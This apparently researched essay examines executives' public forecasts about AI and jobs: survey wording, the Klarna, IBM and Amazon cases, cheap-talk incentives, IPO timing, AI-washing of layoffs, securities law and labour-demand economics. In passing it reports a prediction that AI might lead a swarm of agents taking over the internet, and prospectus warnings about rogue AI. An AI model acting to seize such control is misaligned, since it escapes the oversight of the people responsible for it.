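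These forecasts are far milder than the public warnings. Briggs's estimate of 15 million displaced American workers over ten years averages 1.5 million a year, three times the finance chiefs' number, although his figure is gross and theirs is net. Amodei and Suleyman predicted much faster change in office work. John Graham, a co-author of the finance survey, told Angelo that its results were "not the doomsday job scenario" of the headlines. But he declined to rule out large losses later, saying "Who knows what's going to happen in 2028?"

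The forecasts also seem to conflict with the assurances. Huang calls talk of AI reducing jobs nonsense, but the average American executive expects it to reduce jobs at their own firm. Both could be right if other firms add enough jobs to make up for the losses.

### Why one survey finds 20 per cent and another 99

Surveys of top executives seem to give very different results on AI and jobs, mainly because their questions differ. In EY-Parthenon's survey of 1,200 chief executives, the share who expected AI investment to reduce headcount over the coming year fell from 46 per cent in January 2025 to 24 per cent in December (EY, 2026). IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of the 825 senior executives in a Mercer survey expected AI layoffs by 2028.

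The headline about Mercer's survey overstates the finding. Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of executives expected "at least some headcount reduction", which would include a company that left a single post empty because of AI and laid no one off. In the same survey, according to Mercer, 65 per cent of executives expected to move or retrain between 11 and 30 per cent of their staff because of AI within two years. The second figure is a better guide to what an employee can expect.

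EY's latest figure, 20 per cent, does not continue the fall from 46 to 24 per cent. For *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), EY asked chief executives how AI would change their company's workforce strategy over three years and let them choose up to two of seven answers. Twenty per cent chose "reducing hiring in certain roles". An executive who expected to hire fewer people but thought retraining and redesigned jobs mattered more would not have been counted in that figure. The list did not include cutting existing jobs.

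Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* nevertheless presents the 46 and 20 per cent figures as a trend. PYMNTS does the same, describing a fall in the share expecting "major" job losses, although neither question asked about major losses. The fall from 46 to 24 per cent is better evidence that chief executives became more optimistic during 2025. However, expectations of cuts rose in McKinsey's survey between 2025 and 2026, and British executives' average forecast worsened from minus 0.8 to minus 1.4 per cent during 2025.

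| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer, 2026 | 825 senior executives | At least some headcount reduction within two years | 99% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, 2025–26 | 734 US finance executives | Any role or responsibility that AI will replace | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Staff at all levels where AI is in use | A decline of at least 3% within a year | 39% |
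| Yotzov and colleagues, 2025–26 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Any decline over three years | 26% |
| EY, December 2025 | 1,200 chief executives | AI investment will reduce headcount within a year | 24% |
| EY, spring 2026 | 1,200 chief executives | Less hiring in some roles, as one of two main changes over three years | 20% |

The surveys also sampled companies of different sizes. EY's *How do CEOs reimagine enterprises for a future that keeps rewriting itself?* (2026) covers large companies, four-fifths of which had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Half the firms in the American finance survey had fewer than about 120 employees.

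The wording of a survey question can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 companies with 1,000 employees each all expect AI to let them cut five jobs, for a total of 500. All 100 would count towards Mercer's percentage, but none towards McKinsey's, because each cut is below 3 per cent.

Even the estimates of jobs lost would differ. Yotzov and colleagues treat any fall of less than 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent, so they would estimate 2,500 lost jobs. Baslandze and colleagues would estimate none, because they treat changes below 1 per cent as zero. Real companies vary more than this, so some of the errors cancel out, but averages as small as 0.4 or 0.7 per cent depend heavily on these choices.

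### Klarna, IBM and Amazon

Three well-known companies have made public forecasts about their own staff, and in each case the headcount is easier to establish than how much AI affected it.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That August its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company could shrink from about 3,800 employees to 2,000 in the coming years. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

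Klarna kept shrinking after this news, which many commentators took as proof that the experiment had failed. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later and about 2,900 in autumn 2025, mostly because it did not replace people who left. By then Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Siemiatkowski was wrong about how well AI could serve customers without people, but his forecast of a smaller company has been right so far. Most of the agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna's headcount does not show what happened to them.

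In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs such as human resources. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in roles that did not involve customers, and he said he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of them within five years, which would be about 7,800 jobs by May 2028.

Two years later, Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. He added that IBM's total employment had risen, because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. IBM's annual reports show a fall from about 282,000 employees at the end of 2023 to about 270,000 a year later, though Krishna did not say which period he meant. A couple of hundred is far fewer than an even pace towards 7,800 would have produced by then, but the figure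 covers only one department, and the deadline has not passed.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a memo of 17 June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years". Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October and another 16,000 in January 2026, together nearly 9 per cent of its roughly 350,000 office staff.

The cuts came within months of Jassy's forecast, but he said the October ones were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Amazon explained the January cuts as a way to reduce layers of management, according to Tech Brew. If both explanations are accurate, Jassy's forecast about AI has yet to be tested, even though the workforce has shrunk as he said it would. A chief executive can also make such a forecast come true by ordering the cuts, whatever AI is able to do.

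### Too sure of their forecasts

Executives can be overconfident even when their predictions are right on average. A person is well calibrated if events they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and badly calibrated if results keep falling far above or below the range they thought possible.

Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey tested this in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), using an earlier version of the Duke survey. Over ten years, finance chiefs gave more than 13,300 forecasts of the return on the American stock market. For each, they named a low figure that they thought the return had a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. The return should have landed between the two about 80 per cent of the time, but it did so only 36 per cent of the time.

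The researchers found that finance chiefs who gave overly narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' investments, over which they have more control. Their ranges missed most often when markets were turbulent. This is a reason for caution about executives' predictions for AI, which is changing quickly and whose effects on staffing few managers have seen before.

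Nobody has measured executives' calibration on AI and jobs. McKinsey's results show that respondents expected too many cuts, which is a different error from poor calibration, and most AI surveys ask for a single answer with no range. The American survey that Yotzov and colleagues used asks executives to assign probabilities to different outcomes for their firm's total employment. If it asked about AI in the same way, researchers could later check how often the outcome fell within the executives' range, provided they could agree on how many jobs AI had affected.

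### Why firms' plans do not add up to the economy

Even perfect forecasts from every existing firm would not give the change in total employment. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their surveys leave out new firms and those yet to open, which may hire people because of AI. They also did not ask executives to predict the effects of customers spending more elsewhere when higher productivity raises incomes or lowers prices. Business formation in the United States has been well above its pre-pandemic level since 2021, so the omitted firms could affect the total.

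The answers also leave out some job losses, because the researchers asked how a firm's *own* use of AI would affect its staff. A translation agency that loses its clients to a chatbot may have to lay people off without using AI itself, and its manager could truthfully answer that adopting AI had no effect.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to cut 100 jobs and lowers its prices. A rival that has not adopted AI loses customers and cuts 50 jobs, while a new company that sells AI-based services hires 120 people. A survey of the two insurers would record a loss of 100 jobs, because the rival would not attribute its cuts to its own use of AI and the new company would not be in the sample. The true net loss would be 30 jobs, or 130 if the new company hired only 20 people.

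The insurer's lower prices might also bring in so much business that it needs to hire back some of the 100 people, or hire more than it had let go. Its executives may allow for this in their forecast, but executives at competing insurers cannot all be right if each expects to win the same customers.

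## What do executives gain or risk by what they say about jobs?

Executives answer central bank surveys in confidence and gain little by slanting their answers. When they speak about jobs in public, investors, customers, staff, regulators and voters can hear them, and the reaction affects their companies. A chief executive may still sincerely hold a view that suits the business, since people who expect AI to do great good are more likely to end up running AI companies. A business interest is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

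### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much a listener can learn from a speaker who may want a different outcome. It deals with "cheap talk", meaning messages that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. If they want the same action, the speaker can tell the listener everything and be believed. The more their preferences differ, the vaguer a believable message has to be, and beyond a certain point the listener learns nothing.

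Suppose future job losses are equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (catastrophe), and a chief executive knows the number. A government minister wants the level of preparation to match it. The chief executive would like ten points less preparation, because that means lower taxes and lighter rules. The minister can't trust an exact figure from the chief executive, who would always be tempted to report a number ten points too low.

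The chief executive can still credibly send one of two rough messages, "little harm" if the true number is below 70 and "serious harm" if it is above. The minister then prepares for the middle of the range, which is 35 after the first message and 85 after the second. If the true number is exactly 70, the chief executive would like the minister to prepare for 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. The honest message therefore suits the chief executive better whenever the number is above or below 70. If the chief executive wanted the minister to prepare for a figure at least 25 points below the true number, no such dividing line would exist and the minister should ignore the message.

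In this example, the assurance rules out only the worst 30 points of the scale, while the warning rules out 70. A listener learns more from a statement against the speaker's interest, but has to know what that interest is. The interest of an AI company's head depends on the audience.

### What each audience wants to hear

Investors in an AI developer want to hear that its product can do valuable work, and wages are among the largest costs that AI could save its customers. A prediction that AI will replace half of junior office staff therefore also implies how much those customers might pay. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the company's pitch as leading the market for business AI and transforming the world with it. Investors act on such claims. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing *TIME*, reports that one Anthropic product launch wiped $300 billion off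 the market value of software companies. But investors also dislike strict regulation and public anger, and talk of mass unemployment can provoke both.

Customers have become more skeptical of promised savings. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the consultancy Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that "the value didn't arrive". Altman called worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A seller whose customers have not cut their costs can still promise that they will get more done. Amodei has offered both promises, saying that businesses can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources. He is quoted in *Why Big Tech is postponing the AI jobs doomsday*, an article by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group.

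Employers who want their staff to adopt AI, and perhaps to teach it their work, have good reason to say that jobs are safe. Huang's remark that people will lose their jobs to "somebody who uses AI" also encourages workers to use products that run on Nvidia's chips. Some employees at AI laboratories worry about the technology, and could lose trust in their company if it is too reassuring. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how its model Claude affects the labour market, said it felt as if the company might be "speaking out of both sides of our mouths".

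Assurances about jobs give regulators less reason to tax AI or restrict layoffs, while warnings give them more. But warnings can also win a company a say in the rules, and strict rules may hurt small rivals more than large firms. Speaking out about AI's dangers can also hurt a company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

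Most voters fear job losses from AI, so an assurance is easier for them to hear. Their fears also matter to investors. Before Anthropic's listing, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported that the company's prospectus would discuss public hostility to AI.

Since the statements are public, all these audiences hear them at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that this can make a speaker more honest, if a lie that pleases one audience would do the speaker too much harm with another. Speaking to several audiences can also leave listeners unsure how to correct for the speaker's interest. The minister in the example knew to expect understatement, but someone listening to Amodei cannot tell whether he is more tempted to exaggerate job losses or to play them down.

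### Did the stock-market listings change the message?

Altman and Amodei both sounded calmer about jobs in May 2026, when their companies were preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. Rogelberg reported the two facts together. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* suggests they changed their tone because pension funds and asset managers prefer stability, and because a company that might cause mass unemployment could attract regulators. The article attributes this explanation to unnamed analysts and cites no document or witness, so the timing is the only evidence for it.

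| Date | Statements about jobs | Fundraising and listings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei says AI is "likely" to take over jobs | Anthropic raises billions at a valuation of $183 billion |
| January 2026 | Amodei warns of a lasting underclass | – |
| May 2026 | Amodei says the part of a job that AI can't do will expand; Altman says he was "pretty wrong" | Both companies prepare to list; Anthropic raises $65 billion |
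| June 2026 | Amodei says large, lasting job losses may be intrinsic to AI; Altman says the heaviest users of AI are hiring most | Anthropic submits a draft prospectus on 1 June |
| October–November 2026 | Anthropic includes job displacement among its risks | Anthropic publishes its prospectus on 26 October and starts trading on 19 November |

The listing is a poor explanation for what Amodei said. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and he went back to warning about jobs that same month. Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* reports that he had also warned about them in September 2025, just after the company raised billions. A year later, about a month before the public filing, he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of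 agents that took over the internet. He would be unlikely to say this if he were trying to reassure investors.

Investors needed little reassurance to buy Anthropic's shares. The company raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

The timing fits Altman better, since he has stayed optimistic and OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the listing in 2027. If the listing explains Altman's optimism, he should sound gloomier once the shares are trading, though his tone could also change for other reasons.

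Altman explains his softer message by saying he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level jobs by now. Rogelberg cites supporting research from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. But the lab had published much the same finding in October 2025, and Amodei issued his starkest warning three months later, so new data can't explain why Amodei moved from warning to reassurance and back. Each further month without a significant change may have influenced Altman. Public hostility to AI and customers' complaints about cost may have too, since both gave him reasons to soften his message with or without a listing.

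Other leaders fit neither explanation. Solomon has said the same thing since at least autumn 2025, so neither a listing nor new data changed his mind. But he has an interest in the listings because his bank, Goldman Sachs, led Anthropic's share sale and had the leading role in the planned sales of SpaceX and OpenAI, according to Parekh, who once worked for the bank.

OpenAI's planned listing may have influenced Altman, but executives at companies that were already listed also changed their tone. Huang became more emphatic over the same year, and Nvidia has been listed since 1999. Suleyman softened his forecast in June 2026, and Microsoft is also listed, though it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

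### AI-washing

Employers also choose how to explain layoffs. Saying that AI lets it manage with fewer people makes a company sound better run than admitting to weak sales or excessive hiring does. Critics call it AI-washing when a company says AI caused a layoff or result that had other causes.

News reports on AI layoffs usually rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The figures below come from the firm's report by Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and from two articles in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

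| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 1.2 million | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose sixteenfold between October and November, far faster than AI improved at replacing people. Much of the rise may come from one announcement by Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company based in Cincinnati, Ohio. It said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those are Procter & Gamble's, the November count includes thousands of jobs that will disappear over several years, and some that may not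 disappear at all.

Employers also seem to be using AI to explain job cuts they would once have explained differently. Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 compared with the first eleven months of 2025. Technology companies accounted for most of the cuts attributed to AI before November, yet their total cuts for all reasons rose by only about 25,000. Their other reasons for cutting jobs may have faded just as AI became a reason, but it is at least as likely that some of these layoffs would have happened anyway.

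Even an honest employer may struggle to say whether AI caused its job cuts, since "because of AI" can mean several things. The software may already do the work, or the company may only expect it to. The company may also be cutting jobs to pay for AI, even if the technology replaces nobody.

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, said AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do more. The share price rose by more than a fifth after the announcement, so investors evidently liked some part of it. But Block had grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 four years later, and it might have made large cuts even without AI. Dorsey's explanation also doesn't show how many of the roughly 4,000 jobs AI could do.

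Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software, cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, the following month. It said it needed the money to invest in AI and in sales to large companies. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, denied that AI was simply replacing people but said it would be disingenuous to claim that AI had no effect on how many people the company needed. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, lists Block and Atlassian among the technology companies that have blamed AI for large layoffs.

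Meta eliminated about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, also a tenth of its workforce, and cited AI as one reason. The company is spending heavily on data centres, so the wage savings help pay for AI whether or not AI can do the eliminated jobs. Less than three months later, Zuckerberg published his essay predicting more employment. Like Solomon's assurance, his prediction does not cover his own company's staff.

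Challenger's count could also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity may call its cuts a restructuring, and the count leaves out vacancies that employers never fill. The magazine's October article suggests identifying plain cost-cutting by asking whether the company can name the work that AI will change. For example, if an insurer says software now processes a given share of its claims, outsiders can check that.

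### Interviews and securities filings

An executive who gets a forecast wrong in an interview risks embarrassment, but a mistake in a prospectus can be far more expensive. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the company's directors and the executives who signed the registration statement, though these individuals can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

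Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) writes that the filing lists job displacement as a possible harm to the company, and complains that it leaves out the harm the products could do to everyone else. The company also told investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This warning is close to Amodei's fear of a lasting underclass, but doesn't include his figures or dates.

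Jobs are a minor theme in press coverage of Anthropic's IPO filing. Neither *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) nor *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) mentions them among the main dangers, which include rogue AI, weapons and huge computing bills. Jobs are also a minor theme in Microsoft's annual reports, where the company has for years told shareholders that AI products could damage its reputation if their effects on employment, among other things, prove controversial.

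Such passages are weak evidence that job losses will happen. Companies list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to mention anything that might go wrong, and they need not say how likely it is. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX. Mills calls Anthropic's warnings the most extreme in the history of such filings, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger to sound as normal as possible. Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so Amodei's interviews could carry some legal risk.

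The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects forecasts by companies that are already listed. It created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, such as plans and predictions. An investor who sues over a forecast will normally lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and named the important factors that could make it wrong. The investor will also lose without proof that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without fearing a lawsuit over each mistake.

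The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the October prospectus. Courts have long given similar protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings, which gives companies another reason to list many risks. Now that its shares trade, Anthropic can use the safe harbour for later forecasts.

Huang takes very little legal risk by giving these assurances. The rules against securities fraud apply to interviews as well as filings, but to win a lawsuit, an investor would have to show that he knowingly or recklessly misled shareholders about something that mattered to Nvidia's share price. Courts usually consider broad optimism too vague to meet that standard. A clerk who trusted him and then lost their job to AI would have no claim under these laws, which protect people who buy and sell securities.

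### What makes a statement more credible

A cost makes a statement more believable only if it is higher for a speaker who doesn't believe what they are saying. Suppose a chief executive signs a union agreement guaranteeing everyone's job until 2030. The guarantee costs little if AI leaves plenty of work for people but a great deal if it doesn't, so an executive who privately expected large cuts would be unlikely to sign. Block paid severance and lost experienced workers in its layoffs, but the layoffs would have saved wages whether or not Dorsey believed what he said about AI.

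Amodei has come closer than most executives to arguing against his own interest. In May 2025 he suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3 per cent of the revenue from their models, and noted that this would not benefit him financially. The suggestion makes his warning about jobs somewhat more credible. But it cost him nothing, since his company would pay only if a government adopted the idea.

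Detail also makes a statement more trustworthy, because other people can check it. Procter & Gamble has named a department, a range and a year. Solomon's prediction that Goldman's hiring will "contract a little" over three years is vaguer, but shareholders can compare it with the headcount in the bank's annual reports. It also fits poorly with his optimism about the economy, so he had little reason to make it up. Both statements deserve more trust than his undated claim that the country will go on creating jobs.

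Published data lets outsiders test a claim without waiting for its deadline. Anthropic releases figures on how people use Claude at work, so economists can dispute its conclusions from them, although the company decides what to measure. Altman offered no such data when he told CNBC in June 2026 that, of the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI most were also hiring most. Fast-growing companies can afford both new software and new staff, so the pattern would not show that AI had created the jobs. He could make the claim testable by naming the companies and publishing their headcounts before and after they adopted AI, alongside those of similar companies that had not.

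## How can technology replace workers without reducing total employment?

Most of the executives' assurances rest on the same economic argument, that a technology that takes over people's work also makes goods and services cheaper, customers spend the money they save, and somebody has to produce what they buy. Economists broadly accept that this can happen. Whether it does depends on how much prices fall, how customers respond and what machines still can't do.

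### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. David George of Andreessen Horowitz calls the fear of an AI jobs apocalypse the same fallacy "with updated branding", Lichtenberg reports. One of his examples is farming, where mechanisation early in the twentieth century eliminated jobs equal to about a third of US employment while output nearly tripled. The workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted nearly a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week, but people found new things to want and kept working to pay for them.

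ITIF, Atkinson's think tank, says in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) that savings from higher productivity return to the economy as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices. People spend this money mostly on things that existing occupations provide, such as personal training.

Lost tasks don't have to mean lost jobs, but it doesn't follow that demand for human work must always recover. The economist Daniel Susskind calls that conclusion the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy", according to HRM Online, an Australian human-resources magazine. He agrees that technology increases the amount of work to be done, but machines may be better placed than people to do it. Satnav makes taxi drivers more productive today, but a driverless car will use it to navigate without a driver.

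Susskind (2026) points out in *A World Without Work* that British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. British manufacturers produce 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 40 per cent of the workers. These figures show only that an industry can increase its output without adding jobs, since the workers it sheds could find jobs in other industries. Susskind expects enough work for people in the short and medium run, and calls a lasting shortage possible but not inevitable. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, extra demand might create no jobs. Otherwise, total employment depends on several effects, some of which raise it and some of which lower it.

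### Three effects on the demand for labour

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. If an insurer buys software that checks claim forms, for example, it needs fewer clerks for each claim. This displacement effect always lowers the demand for labour.

The insurer presumably bought the software because it costs less than the clerks. If the insurer passes the saving on to customers, it may sell more policies and need more people for the remaining tasks, such as talking to customers whose houses have burned down. Its customers also have more money to spend on other things. Both are part of the productivity effect, which raises demand for labour.

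The insurer may also need people for tasks that hardly existed before, such as investigating AI-generated photographs of damage. This is called the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks that people do better than machines always raise the demand for labour. But nothing guarantees that as many new tasks will appear as old ones disappear.

Total pay equals the value of output multiplied by the share that goes to workers, so if average pay is unchanged, AI can reduce that share without reducing employment as long as output grows enough. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive 60 per cent of it, or $60 billion. If AI took over enough tasks to cut their share to 54 per cent and output stayed the same, total pay would fall to $54 billion and one job in ten would disappear. Output would have to grow by 11 per cent, after inflation, to bring total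 pay back to $60 billion. If new tasks raised the workers' share from 54 to 57 per cent, growth of about 5 per cent would be enough.

The net effect of technology on employment has not always been equally favourable. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their study to automation displacing workers faster, new tasks for workers emerging more slowly, and productivity growing more slowly.

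### One industry with rising productivity

To see the productivity effect, suppose workers in one industry become 25 per cent more productive. Each unit then takes 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 of the labour it took before. If the price is proportional to labour cost, it also falls to 0.8 of its old level.

Sales then depend on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Sales are multiplied by 0.8^(−*e*). Employment equals sales times the labour needed for each unit, so it is multiplied by 0.8^(1−*e*).

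| Elasticity | Sales compared with before | Employment compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.25 (up 25%) |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 (unchanged) |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 (down 11%) |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 (down 20%) |

The industry gains jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and loses them if it is below 1. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives a more extreme version of the bottom row. Ten workers who each make one calculator a day become able to make ten each. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm lays off nine of the workers.

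The table assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, wages and customers' incomes do not change, and competition makes the price fall as much as labour cost does. If the owners kept the whole saving as profit, the price would not fall, customers would buy no more, and one worker in five would lose their job whatever the elasticity.

The table also leaves out costs other than labour. If wages make up half the cost of a product and the other half does not change, the price falls by only 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 23 per cent and employment falls by about 1 per cent, instead of rising by 25 per cent as in the table. The industry would need an elasticity of about 2.1 to keep all its workers. Most products have costs besides labour, so an elasticity slightly above 1 will often be too low to protect jobs.

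### Textiles, steel and cars

Demand elasticity changes over long periods. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses this change to explain why employment in American textile, steel and car manufacturing grew and then shrank, even as productivity kept rising.

During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. In 1958 American makers of cotton and synthetic fabrics had more than 300,000 production workers, but by 2011 they had 16,000. Over the same years, the number of production workers in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

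Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. Someone with very little cloth will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but can't afford curtains. As cloth gets cheaper, people can afford to buy it for curtains and other uses, and sales rise quickly. Once people have nearly all the cloth they want, further price cuts increase sales only a little.

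The next table gives his estimates of the elasticity early and late in each industry's history. The changes in employment are based on the same 25 per cent rise in productivity as before.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Change in employment | Late elasticity | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | +29% | 0.02 (1995) | −20% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +74% | 0.16 (1982) | −17% |
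| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +262% | 0.15 (2007) | −17% |

The early gains are too large, because the elasticity would already have started to fall as the price fell. Bessen calls his estimates very rough. He also fitted his demand curves to the same history they explain, so their close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Imports account for some of the job losses, from 1982 in steel and from 1995 in textiles. But the rise and fall of employment is visible in the record without any model.

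In Bessen's model, the speed of AI's progress does not alone determine whether it destroys jobs, though many people expect job losses because AI is improving so fast. Faster progress creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but it also satisfies that demand sooner. Bessen limited his analysis to the following ten or twenty years, partly because AI might by then have satisfied much of the demand for financial, health and other services.

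When he wrote, paralegal jobs had increased alongside software that searches legal documents, which suggests that demand for legal work was still far from met. Nobody has shown how much further that demand can grow. The same uncertainty applies to Huang's claim that companies are hiring more software engineers. Textile employment also grew for decades, and nobody could tell from that growth when it would end.

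### The Jevons argument and Amodei's 90 per cent

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "a confusion of ideas" to expect greater efficiency to reduce coal use. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies the same reasoning to professional services. In a note published by Apollo (2026), he argued that AI will make the services of lawyers, accountants and consultants cheaper, so customers will buy more of them and these professions will employ more people. He calls this the "Jevons employment effect".

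Slok is in effect claiming that demand for these services is elastic enough. That may be true, but his note also states a general rule that "cheaper inputs don't shrink industries". Cloth and steel became far cheaper, and their American makers now employ a small fraction of the workers they once did. The comparison with coal also works only where AI makes workers more productive. Where AI does the whole job, AI is the resource that becomes cheaper, so companies will use more AI.

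Slok (2026), in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, uses radiology as one example, attributing the growth in scans, and with it in radiologists' jobs, to a 70 per cent fall in the cost of PET, CT and MRI scans. But scans can become cheaper because scanners do, which creates work for radiologists without automating any of it. A better test of the Jevons argument would be an occupation in which technology had greatly reduced the human time needed for each unit of work.

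Amodei made an argument of that kind on 5 May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase. He said that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the last 10 per cent expands and people become ten times as productive. He credited the idea to Slok and the economist Alex Imas, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

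Suppose ten lawyers handle 100 cases a year, and AI then does 90 per cent of the work on each case. The ten could now handle 1,000 cases, so they all keep their jobs only if clients bring about that many. If clients bring 300, three lawyers are enough.

If the price of a case also fell by 90 per cent, an elasticity of 1 would produce that tenfold increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of cases would only about triple and two-thirds of the lawyers would lose their jobs. But legal fees also pay for offices, insurance and now AI. If lawyers' time made up 60 per cent of the fee and the other costs stayed the same, the fee would fall by only 54 per cent. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 3 to rise tenfold. Bessen's early estimates for steel and cars are higher, so an elasticity that high is possible, but only in a market with much unmet demand.

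The lawyers could also spend longer on the work that remains in each case. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and uses the time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. If the remaining work took twice as long, each case would need a fifth of the old time, and five times as many cases would keep the lawyers as busy as before. But clients would have to be willing to pay for the extra care. Otherwise, as Gans notes, lawyers may have less to do, and firms will need fewer of them.

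Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause a "big disruption". Even where demand is elastic, customers take time to discover a cheaper service and firms take time to expand. Employers can cut staff much sooner, so employment could fall for some years before it recovers.

### Where the savings go

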